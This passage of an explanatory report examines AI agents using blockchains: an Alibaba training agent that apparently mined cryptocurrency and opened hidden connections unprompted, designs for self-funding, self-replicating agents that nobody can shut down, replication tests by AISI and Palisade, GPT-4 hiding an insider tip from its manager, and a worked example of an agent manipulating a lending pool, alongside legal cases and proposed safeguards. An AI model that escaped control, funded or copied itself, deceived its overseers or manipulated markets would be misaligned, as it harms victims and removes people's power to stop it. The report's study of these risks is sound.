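Investigators could trace the money, as they do with other crypto crime. The model could also refuse to answer. A question about a balloon looks innocent on its own, so Allen and colleagues suggest that oracle services also show the model the contract's code. They acknowledge that this would sometimes block harmless requests and that somebody could set up an oracle service without such checks.

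A planted news story could also persuade the model that a crime had taken place, and the contract would pay out with no way to get the money back. This risk might put off the people funding the scheme. A language model makes such a contract easier to build, but a person could publish it just as well as an agent could.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency unprompted

The pyramid scheme and the red balloon are hypothetical. Marino and Juels also cite three real incidents, but in two of them the agents, Lobstar Wilde and AIXBT, lost money instead of taking it. The third is closer to what Marino and Juels fear. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba describe it in *Let It Flow* (2025), their report on ROME, a model they trained to carry out software tasks.

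Part of the training worked by trial and error, with the model running code on Alibaba's cloud servers. The company's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from those servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach Alibaba's internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining, which earns coins in return for computing power. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred over several training runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent had used tools and run code. According to the logs, the agent had started these actions itself, although they were neither requested in its tasks nor needed to complete them.

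Marino and Juels write that the agent opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency. Wang and colleagues report a hidden connection to an outside computer and the use of Alibaba's graphics processors for mining as separate observations. They do not say how much the agent mined or who would have received the coins, so it is unclear whether it was trying to obtain money. Trial-and-error training rewards a model for succeeding at its tasks, but the model tries many kinds of action along the way, and one that has read a lot of code may have come across mining software.

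The logs and repeated alerts are still good evidence that an agent can start using crypto without anyone giving it a wallet or a reason to. Marino and Juels conclude that developers should test all agents for this ability, including those meant for other work. In this case the agent was easy to stop, because Alibaba owned the servers and its firewall detected the traffic.

### Deciding for itself and running by itself

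Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agent" for an agent that nobody can shut down. Someone might build one on purpose, or an agent that provides an ordinary service might escape its intended environment and copy itself elsewhere.

They distinguish two meanings of "autonomous". An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on its own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. It has execution autonomy if nobody can tamper with it or switch it off. An unstoppable agent would need both. Lobstar Wilde had a good deal of intelligence autonomy, since it chose whom to give tokens to, but its creator could end a session at any time. No one can pause Uniswap's core contracts, so they have execution autonomy, but they only apply a formula.

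Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet lets an agent "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues reply that a wallet provides neither kind of autonomy, because it doesn't make the model smarter and an administrator can still turn off the server. It only automates payments, and an agent can also automate them through a bank's software. This is consistent with Marino and Juels, who use "autonomy" to describe the agent's transactions and contracts, which may be impossible to stop even if someone can shut down the agent.

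### What sealed hardware and decentralised hosting add

A trusted execution environment would bring an agent closer to execution autonomy. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), such hardware hides a running program from the machine's operator, checks the program before launching it, encrypts stored data and can prove to outsiders which code is running. An agent could create its private key inside the environment, and the operator could then neither take the money nor rewrite the agent's instructions. Newer designs extend the protection to graphics processors, so the language model could run inside one too.

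The operator can still unplug the machine. If the only copy of the key is sealed inside that processor, nobody can access the agent's money once the machine is unplugged for good. Allen and colleagues add that users have to trust the manufacturer to have built the chip as promised and kept no copy of its secret key, and that attackers may find flaws in the hardware.

Decentralised hosting frees an agent from depending on one company's server. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS and Oasis that lets developers run agents on Oasis's blockchain network, whose computers have trusted execution environments. If one operator leaves, another can take over as long as it can restore the agent's data and keys. The agent still depends on the network's rules, on enough operators staying, and on its own ability to pay them. If it uses a commercial language model, it also depends on the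 model's provider.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) shows how modest design choices could remove most of these dependencies. If an agent earns its own income and controls its spending, its funder can no longer stop it by withholding money. Sealed hardware, or a key split among several parties, takes control away from the operator. If the agent can also derive new keys from its own, it can create offspring. With all these features, no single operator could stop the agent, although it would still need a working blockchain. The paper therefore recommends building a way for people to vote to pause the agent before letting it earn and reproduce, but a malicious designer would ignore this advice.

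Such agents remain mostly an idea. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which classifies projects that combine agents and blockchains, lists agents that fund themselves from blockchain income among the categories with the fewest projects.

### Paying the rent

An agent needs money, computing power and access to a capable model to keep running. It also needs copies of itself to survive the loss of a server. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) connects these needs in two loops. In the first, the agent earns money and spends it on staying online. In the second, it rents another server once it has saved enough and installs a copy of itself there.

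Suppose an agent starts with $10,000 and pays $20 a day, or about 83 cents an hour, for a server and a model. To cover its costs without using up its capital, it needs

yearly return = ($20 × 365) / $10,000 = 73%

With no income, the $10,000 lasts 500 days, and a return of 20 per cent a year would add less than three months. If the agent made copies of itself, the money would run out sooner unless the copies also earned. Ten copies sharing the $10,000 would spend it in 50 days. An agent with $182,500 would need hardly any skill, because the interest on a deposit paying 4 per cent a year would cover its costs.

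There is little evidence that an agent could earn enough by its own efforts to cover costs of $20 a day. Most language-model agents in public trading tests lost money. The search of 2,849 contracts for unknown flaws would have made $218, enough for 11 days. Selling services looks no better, since only 249 of the 811 sellers behind Coinbase's x402 listings on Base had ever earned at least $10, half a day's costs. Public attention has been the most successful source of income so far. Free tokens and trading fees raised Lobstar Wilde's wallet above $300,000, enough for 41 years if the balance kept its value. But few agents are likely to become famous, and fame makes an agent harder to hide.

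Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) tested both loops in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, with programs that followed fixed rules and used no language model. Each program ran on a rented server, shared freely licensed videos and held a bitcoin wallet. Every 12 hours it checked its funds, extended its lease if necessary, and rented a server for a copy of itself if that would still leave it about three months' rent. A program about to run out of money sent the remainder to the program in the fleet that had the most.

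The researchers ran the real code in a simulation of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace. Starting with €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and had run out of money by day 153. With simulated income, it kept 40 to 80 servers running over 510 days, while 190 individual servers expired. Programs that kept smaller reserves multiplied faster, and those with larger reserves did not survive better when income paused, so the fleet tended to keep smaller reserves over time. This result concerns only a savings rule, but it shows how copying can favour traits that nobody chose.

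The fleet could replace any lost server, but it could still have been stopped. Every server came through one marketplace. Each program also checked a public code repository once a minute and installed any change it found, so whoever controlled the repository could have stopped them all with a single update. Dogariu and Pouwelse say a real deployment would need protection against malicious updates, and a system for voting on updates is in development.

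### Computing power, models and copies

An agent can't open a bank account because it has no legal identity, but it may not need an account to buy computing power. *Self-Sovereign Agent* lists services, such as OpenRouter, that sell access to language models for crypto, and reports that some cloud companies have begun to rent out servers the same way. The agent can also avoid model providers by running a downloadable model. In one set of hacking and self-copying tests in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the downloadable Qwen3.6-27B, which can run on consumer hardware, matched GPT-5.4. These tests do not show that Qwen would be as good as GPT-5.4 at earning money.

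The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked whether models can perform the tasks they would need to copy themselves across the internet, such as passing identity checks at financial services and buying computing power. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 such tasks, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping access to it.

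AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". A model would have to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing. A model with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI also had no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

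Allen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that AI agents could not yet copy themselves onto outside computers, based on earlier research in which models struggled to pass identity checks. By then, the research group Palisade had shown in a test that models could avoid such checks by breaking into a computer instead of renting one. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate of the leading models rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. In one run, a Qwen agent spread to machines in four countries, and its copies then attacked more machines. Commercial models such as Claude and GPT cannot access the files they would need to copy themselves, so Palisade had them install Qwen instead.

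Palisade's public simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, but it assumed an endless supply of vulnerable targets. In the actual tests, the researchers set up weakly defended computers and told the agents which ones to attack. Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would be hard to miss, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. His objection is weaker for a smaller model such as Qwen3.6-27B, whose 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes at the common size of two bytes each, though that is still a lot of traffic for a monitored network.

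Both sets of tests measured what agents could do when researchers asked, not whether they were inclined to escape. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but describes full escape as hypothetical and perhaps near. Anthropic has given a similar warning, according to the blog post *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026* (Ganglani, 2026).

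### Who could still cut it off?

A cloud company can delete the agent's server, and a model provider can refuse its requests. Either would stop most current agents immediately. But the company first has to identify which account is the agent's, and stopping an agent with copies at several hosts would require removing every copy. If the hosts are in different countries, the authorities in each may have to act.

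Circle and Tether can freeze the stablecoins held at an address, so an agent that pays its bills in dollars would be very vulnerable. It could keep its savings in ether, which no company can freeze, but if ether halved in price, the 500 days in the example would shrink to 250. Exchanges that check identities can also stop an agent from turning tokens into ordinary money, though that matters less if its suppliers accept crypto. Marino and Juels point out that criminals launder a lot of money through stablecoins despite these controls.

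The public ledger may be the agent's greatest weakness, because the agent has to keep paying for hosting and the ledger records those payments. Once investigators have linked one address to the agent, they can trace its payments to the hosting company and ask for the server those payments cover. Services that mix many users' funds can break this trail, although large, regular payments are harder to disguise than a single transfer.

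Marino and Juels accept that these controls weaken the four properties and would make the harms milder. They also accept that the underlying worry may be exaggerated, since developers may learn to make agents reliably safe. An agent is therefore unlikely to survive a determined effort to stop it, but the controls offer less protection against an agent that nobody has noticed or that does its damage within minutes.

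### Old harms with a new actor?

Marino and Juels argue that new kinds of harm come from combining the properties of AI agents with those of blockchains. Agents can operate on a large scale, make errors or be misaligned, pursue intermediate goals such as gathering money, and develop dangerous abilities that their makers did not expect. Marino and Juels cite these properties in reply to the objection that such harms are familiar crypto crimes committed by agents instead of people, who ran pyramid schemes, laundered money and hired criminals through blockchains long before AI agents could.

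This is a good reason to expect more harm, or harm that nobody intended. It is a weaker reason to call the harm "categorically new", since fixed-rule programs already run scams at scale and a buggy contract can lose money without any criminal intent. The clearest novelty is that an arrest may not end the harm. Police can stop a human fraudster by arresting them, but an agent that has escaped its owner's control can keep operating after the owner is arrested.

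### Kill switches and other safeguards

Marino and Juels propose testing agents before release for a tendency to create scam contracts, hide transactions or buy on illegal markets. They also recommend spending limits, reversible transactions, and wallets that need a second signature from a person or a more trusted agent. Wallet companies and exchanges could watch for suspicious behaviour by agents, and stablecoin issuers could require proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan, for unusual payments. Allen and colleagues suggest circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent's permissions if it suddenly spends much faster than usual.

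Marino and Juels suggest that contracts published by agents include a kill switch, a function that lets an authorised person disable the contract. In the pyramid scheme, a kill switch pulled after 100 people had joined would protect everyone who came later. It would not help the 55 who had already lost their deposits, because the contract would have paid out all the money. The switch also creates a risk, since anyone who steals its key could shut down a good contract.

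A kill switch has to be in the contract's code from the start. It can help when an agent publishes a faulty contract by mistake, but an agent that intends to defraud people can leave it out. Companies that supply agents with tools for publishing contracts could add one by default, although an agent that can write its own tools could avoid using theirs.

Marino and Juels want these controls to apply only to AI agents, because other blockchain users would resist them. But the ledger does not show which addresses belong to agents, so the controls would reach only agents whose owners or wallet companies identify them. They would miss an agent that has escaped or works for a criminal.

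## Who answers for an AI agent's trades, and which rules apply?

The law treats an AI agent as a tool, not a legal person, so nobody can sue or imprison it. It cannot owe damages or own money, even if it holds the only copy of a private key. Anyone it harms has to find a person or company to hold responsible.

The word "agent" is misleading here, because in law an agent is someone who acts for another person and can be liable for doing it badly. The *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The law firm Linklaters similarly concludes that, under the usual principles of agency, companies remain responsible for what their AI agents do. It also quotes the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, as saying "there is no AI exemption".

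### One manipulation, five possible defendants

Suppose an owner gives an agent some cash and a million units of a thinly traded token, and tells it to make the account grow. The token trades in a single pool with 1,000,000 tokens and 100,000 USDC, so its price is 10 cents. A lending contract takes its price from that pool and lends up to half the value of the collateral. The agent deposits its million tokens, which would let it borrow 50,000 USDC. Although nobody has told it to manipulate the price, it then spends 41,421 USDC buying more tokens from the pool, which doubles the price to 20 cents. It borrows 100,000 USDC and sells the tokens it just bought for what it paid, ignoring fees. If it never repays the loan, the lender is left with a million tokens that would fetch only 50,000 USDC in the pool, a loss of 50,000 USDC.

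The owner is the most obvious defendant because they gave the instruction and received the money. A claim for the return of money often succeeds without proof that the defendant planned anything, but a criminal conviction usually requires a guilty state of mind. An owner who learns from the agent's log that it manipulated the market, and leaves the agent running, will find it hard to call a second manipulation an accident.

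Klungness and Rosenthal explain in *The Rise (and Risks) of AI Agents in Crypto* that the developer could face claims for negligence or for a defective product. The lender might argue that a careful developer would have stopped the agent from spending 41 per cent of a pool's cash reserve in one trade. But American courts often reject such claims when the only loss is money. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a bad loan. Klungness and Rosenthal recommend terms of service that limit the developer's liability. These may protect the developer against claims by the owner, who accepted the terms, but the lender never accepted them. The developer also has to comply with the language model's licence, which may prohibit uses such as financial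 advice.

A wallet provider that only supplies software does not see the trades. A provider that keeps the key and signs each transaction could have refused to sign, but if the owner's policy allowed purchases of up to $50,000, it did what it had agreed to do. To hold the provider liable, the lender would need to show that it ignored a clear warning or broke a legal duty to monitor its customers.

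If the agent had traded on an exchange run by a company, the EU's crypto regulation, MiCA, would require that company to look for market abuse and report its suspicions. A pool's contract has no staff to do this. A company may run a website through which people use the pool, but an agent can call the contract directly.

The lending contract's developers chose a source whose price one trade could double, so the people who supplied the money might sue them. An American case about Uniswap only partly helps the developers. Investors who had lost money on scam tokens sued the exchange's developers, and in 2023 a judge dismissed the case, comparing it to suing the maker of a self-driving car because someone used the car to rob a bank. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal securities claims in 2025. But Uniswap's contracts had worked as intended, whereas the lending contract had a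 design flaw.

### Whose intent?

To prove price manipulation under US commodities law, the authorities usually have to show that the defendant could influence the price, that the price was artificial, that the defendant caused the artificial price, and that the defendant intended to cause it. In the example, the ledger and the pool's formula provide much of the proof for the first three. They don't show intent, because a trader who sincerely thinks the token is underpriced and spends 41,421 USDC on it moves the price just as far.

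With human traders, investigators look for messages discussing the plan. Here the owner had no plan, and the law does not recognise a program as having intentions. A similar problem arises in competition law when programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners.

One solution is to require less than intent. Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American derivatives markets, also covers reckless conduct. An owner might be reckless if they gave an agent a large budget and no limits after it had already manipulated one token, but probably not if they had no warning. *MEV law after Avi Eisenberg's (partial) victory* argues that the rule could cover strategies such as sandwiching or manipulating an oracle even if the trader made no false statement, although courts have not settled this.

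Under MiCA, a trade can be manipulation if it is likely to send a misleading signal about a token's price or push the price to an abnormal level. The definition does not mention intent, so the owner could not escape liability simply by proving that they had none. But it makes an exception for trades made for legitimate reasons, so the agent's reason for trading still matters. MiCA's ban also covers only tokens that trade on a regulated platform or that someone has applied to list on one. The token in the example trades only in a pool, so the ban would not apply to it.

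### Can investigators rely on the agent's own explanation?

A language-model agent often writes down its reasoning before it acts. These records can help establish intent, but a 2023 experiment also shows their limits. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio for a company that was doing badly. Its manager had made clear that trading on inside information was forbidden. When a colleague passed it a secret tip about a coming merger, GPT-4 bought the shares in about three-quarters of runs. When the manager asked why, it usually hid the tip and said it had acted on market trends.

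In that experiment, GPT-4's private notes weighing the tip were better evidence than its report to the manager. A company that kept only the reports would have had a false record. But the researchers put the model under heavy pressure in a scenario designed to tempt it, so the result does not show how often an agent would behave this way in ordinary use. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

Apollo later used the same scenario with Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to recognise deception from the numbers inside the model as it wrote. In tests that included the insider-trading scenario, the classifier caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers when set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The classifier might help a company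 that runs its own model, but investigators cannot use it if they have only the ledger or if the model's provider keeps the model private.

Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2024) ran a related test at the Bank of Italy, *Chat Bankman-Fried*. They asked nine models to play the head of a crypto firm that could pay its debts with customers' money. The models differed widely in how likely they were to do so, and the expected profit and the strictness of regulation affected their choices. An owner's choice of model and prompt can therefore affect the outcome, and a court could examine that choice when deciding whether the owner was careful.

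### Eisenberg and Mango Markets

In 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg used much the same method as the agent in the example. He pushed up the price of MNGO, the token of the DeFi platform Mango Markets, then borrowed against his inflated holdings and withdrew about $110 million. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication), but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025.

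The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he had made no false statement. Prosecutors argued that pressing "borrow" implied that his collateral was valuable, but the platform calculated the collateral's value itself and had no terms of service. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the judge's finding that the word "borrow" did not even establish a duty to repay. The agent's owner in the earlier example could try the same defence if the lending contract had no terms of service.

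The two commodities convictions, by contrast, failed because the trial took place in the wrong district. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), prosecutors tried to justify the location by pointing to a contractor's staff in Manhattan, who had helped detect the manipulation, and to an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried to withdraw tokens. The judge ruled that neither was an essential part of Eisenberg's conduct. An AI agent's owner, server and victims may all be in different places, so this problem could become common.

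That ruling did not make the manipulation lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the court judged the trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, so Mango's lack of rules did not excuse those trades. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that prosecutors could charge Eisenberg again on the two vacated counts. They appealed the acquittal on the third. The ruling had not been reversed by November 2026, when another New York judge relied on it.

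### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

That judge, Jessica Clarke, was deciding the case of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who took about $25 million from the owners of three sandwich bots in April 2023. The brothers ran validators on Ethereum and published trades to attract the bots. When one of their validators got its turn to propose a block, they sent an invalid signature to the system that was supposed to hide the block's contents from them, and a bug made the system reveal the contents. The brothers then replaced their purchases with sales, which left the bots holding tokens that were hard to sell.

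The trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict. DL News' *Jury left sleepless, crying and confused as mistrial declared in ‘MEV bros’* describes a dispute over whether the brothers could be guilty if they had not known that their acts were illegal. At a later hearing (DL News' *Court dispatch*), prosecutors argued that nearly every step had been a trick, and that under its specifications the software was supposed to prevent validators from altering blocks. The defence replied that publishing a trade involves no promise about its place in a block. The brothers had lost some of their deposit for the invalid signature, but their lawyer called this penalty a "disincentive", not a rule.

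Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that she found no false statement in either the bait trades or the signature. She distinguished the case from spoofing, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel. Spoofing on a regulated market breaks the market's rules and creates a false impression of demand, but no comparable terms bound the brothers on Ethereum. According to Protos' *Code is Law*, she did not decide whether their behaviour was moral or broke other laws.

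The acquittal is probably final. Since a 1977 Supreme Court decision, American prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury fails to agree. They could appeal in Eisenberg's case because a jury had convicted him, and an appeals court could restore that verdict.

Under these two rulings, an agent that misleads other programs purely through its trades might not be committing wire fraud if the market has no rules. But an agent still makes a false statement if it tells buyers that a worthless token is backed by dollars. An exchange can also change the legal position by requiring users to accept terms, and Steptoe suggests that such terms might have brought the brothers' case closer to spoofing.

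### Can anyone own an immutable contract?

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* concerned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mix users' funds. The US Treasury sanctioned the contracts in 2022 because North Korean hackers had laundered money through them. Six users sued. The sanctions law let the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest, so the court had to decide whether the contracts were property.

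In November 2024, an appeals court ruled that Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts were not property that the Treasury could sanction. Owners can normally keep others from using their property, but nobody could do that with these contracts after the developers gave up the power to change them. The ruling did not cover contracts that someone can still alter. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a district court permanently barred it from enforcing the original designation the following month.

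If an agent publishes an immutable contract, the authorities may therefore be unable to treat it as somebody's property, but they can still prosecute the people behind it. In August 2025, a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. DL News reported in March 2026 that his request for an acquittal was still pending.

### Trading controls that DeFi lacks

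In ordinary markets, regulators require firms to limit in advance what their trading programs can do. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, applies to investment firms whose algorithms decide the details of orders with little or no human involvement. This covers fixed-rule bots as well as AI agents. Firms must test their systems, set limits on orders, monitor trading and tell their regulator that they trade this way. Detailed rules also require a "kill" function that can cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders at once.

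In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with access to an exchange to use their own controls to reject an order before it goes out if it would exceed a preset credit limit or looks like a mistake. A $20,000 limit would have kept the agent's purchase for 41,421 USDC from reaching the market. The SEC brought its first case under this rule against Knight Capital, which paid a $12 million penalty.

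American stock exchanges also have rules to curb sudden price moves. During most of the trading day, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 stops all trading for 15 minutes, as does a 13 per cent fall. A 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day. For larger shares priced above $3, a separate system prevents trades more than 5 per cent from the recent average price for most of the day, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the limit. Such a share could not double in price in a single trade, as the token did.

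All of these controls depend on a firm that a regulator can fine. A private individual's agent can send a transaction directly to a pool, so no broker checks it. The owner can set similar limits in the agent's wallet, but these mainly protect the owner. Nobody requires owners to set limits that protect the market, and an owner who hopes to profit from manipulation has no reason to set them.

### Duties to freeze stablecoins

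Stablecoins are an exception because an identifiable company issues them. The GENIUS Act became American law in July 2025 and takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. It requires issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break the law, and to obey lawful orders to freeze or destroy particular tokens. Such an order must come from a court or an authorised agency, identify the tokens or accounts reasonably precisely, and be open to review. American platforms can offer a foreign issuer's coins only if the issuer has the technical ability to comply.

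MiCA has no matching duty for issuers to build a freezing function. It focuses on the reserves behind a stablecoin and the holder's right to redeem it. Freezes in the EU are based on sanctions law, court orders and the powers that MiCA gives national authorities in market-abuse cases.

Freezing would help the lender in the example only if the agent kept the 100,000 USDC. The agent could swap it for ether in the next block, 12 seconds later, while a court order might take days. The stablecoins would then belong to whoever sold the ether, perhaps an innocent trader or a pool with many depositors. A freeze works better against savings that an agent keeps for weeks, or against a stolen sum too large to convert quickly.

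### What regulators say about agents

Most financial regulators have applied existing duties to AI instead of writing new ones. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said in May 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions that AI tools make. CFTC staff advised in December 2024 that regulated firms must follow the same rules whether they use AI themselves or buy it from a supplier. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a proposal that would have made brokers deal with conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour.

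Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it does not plan extra rules for AI. In January 2026, it opened a review of how AI, including agents that act on a customer's behalf, could affect retail finance in the long term. International bodies have mostly studied the risks. IOSCO, the association of securities regulators, published a report on AI in capital markets in March 2025. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board called for better data on how firms use AI.

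These statements are clear for a bank or broker, but they do little about an individual who downloads an agent and connects it to a wallet. IOSCO's 2023 recommendations on DeFi are more relevant to that case. IOSCO advises regulators to identify the people who control a supposedly decentralised service and hold them responsible. This approach works for a lending contract with an administrator's key, but much less well for a contract that nobody can change.

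### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | What it could stop | What it would miss | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity for agents | Harm by an agent whose owner nobody can find | Agents that use unlabelled addresses | Owners and wallet providers |
| Registration | Careless use by firms and known traders | Criminals and escaped agents | Developers and owners, especially small ones |
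| Controls at exchanges and issuers | Cashing out, and holding stolen stablecoins | Trades between unfreezable tokens | Exchanges, issuers and their customers |
| Monitoring of ledgers | Repeated schemes with a recognisable pattern | Single fast attacks | Analysts, and people they wrongly flag |
| Circuit breakers in contracts | Sudden price manipulation | Slow manipulation | Everyone who uses the contract |

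*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. If a lending contract accepted only identified agents, the lender would know whom to sue. But the ledger does not show which addresses belong to agents, so the rule would be easy to avoid unless the contract required identification from everyone. The public registries that agents already use show only that someone created an entry, not who.

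In 2015, the CFTC proposed to register some automated traders and let officials see their source code without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret, and the CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020. Source code would reveal less about a language-model agent than about a conventional trading program, because the agent's behaviour depends on a model that another company may own and on what the agent reads at the time.

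Marino and Juels suggest adapting fraud-detection systems to look for "signatures" of agents in ledger data. If agents are rare, however, even an accurate detector will be wrong about most of the addresses it flags. Suppose 10,000 of a million addresses belong to agents, and a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of agents and 95 per cent of other addresses. It flags 9,500 agents and 49,500 other addresses, so about five in six flags are wrong. Investigators could use the list to decide where to look, but an exchange that froze every flagged account would mostly hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Marino and Juels also want researchers to study how an agent might trick a person into approving an unusual payment without thinking.

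A circuit breaker in the pool would have worked better against the manipulation in the example, because it works without identifying the trader. If the pool had blocked any trade that moved the price more than 10 per cent from its level an hour earlier, the agent could have spent only 4,881 USDC before reaching the limit. At 11 cents a token, it could then have borrowed 55,000 USDC instead of 100,000. The period matters a great deal, because if the limit applied to each block separately, the agent could double the price in eight blocks, or about a minute and a half.

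The same breaker could block honest users from trading. If the token's issuer went bankrupt, holders could not sell below 9 cents for the first hour, and the lender would keep accepting the token at too high a price. A trader could also spend a few thousand dollars to push the price to the limit and stop others from buying. The lender could avoid much of this without restricting trades by taking its price from several markets or averaging it over time.

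### Objections from privacy and open access

Identity rules would reduce privacy more on a blockchain than at a bank, because once anyone publicly links an address to a name, everyone can see that person's whole trading history. Even a label that said only "AI agent" could be harmful, because it would help sandwich bots find slow, predictable traders. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible compromise, in which people would use credentials to prove to a service that they are human without disclosing who they are. People could still lend or sell their credentials to agents, and issuers would decide who gets them.

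The other main objection is that rules could restrict open access. Anyone can now write a bot, run a validator or use a pool without asking permission. Coin Center, a think tank that defends this openness, told the court in the Peraire-Bueno case that a conviction would "massively chill public participation" by imposing a new code of conduct on validators, according to DL News. It worried that prosecutors would make up the rules after the event. This argument is weaker against rules that a legislature publishes in advance, though even clear rules can exclude a student or a small developer who cannot afford a lawyer.

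The objection is strongest against requiring everyone to register and verify their identity, because this would burden many honest users and a criminal's agent would ignore it. It is weaker against duties for stablecoin issuers and exchanges, which already identify customers and can already block funds. But the more legal duties these companies have, the more reason criminals have to use ether and pools instead.
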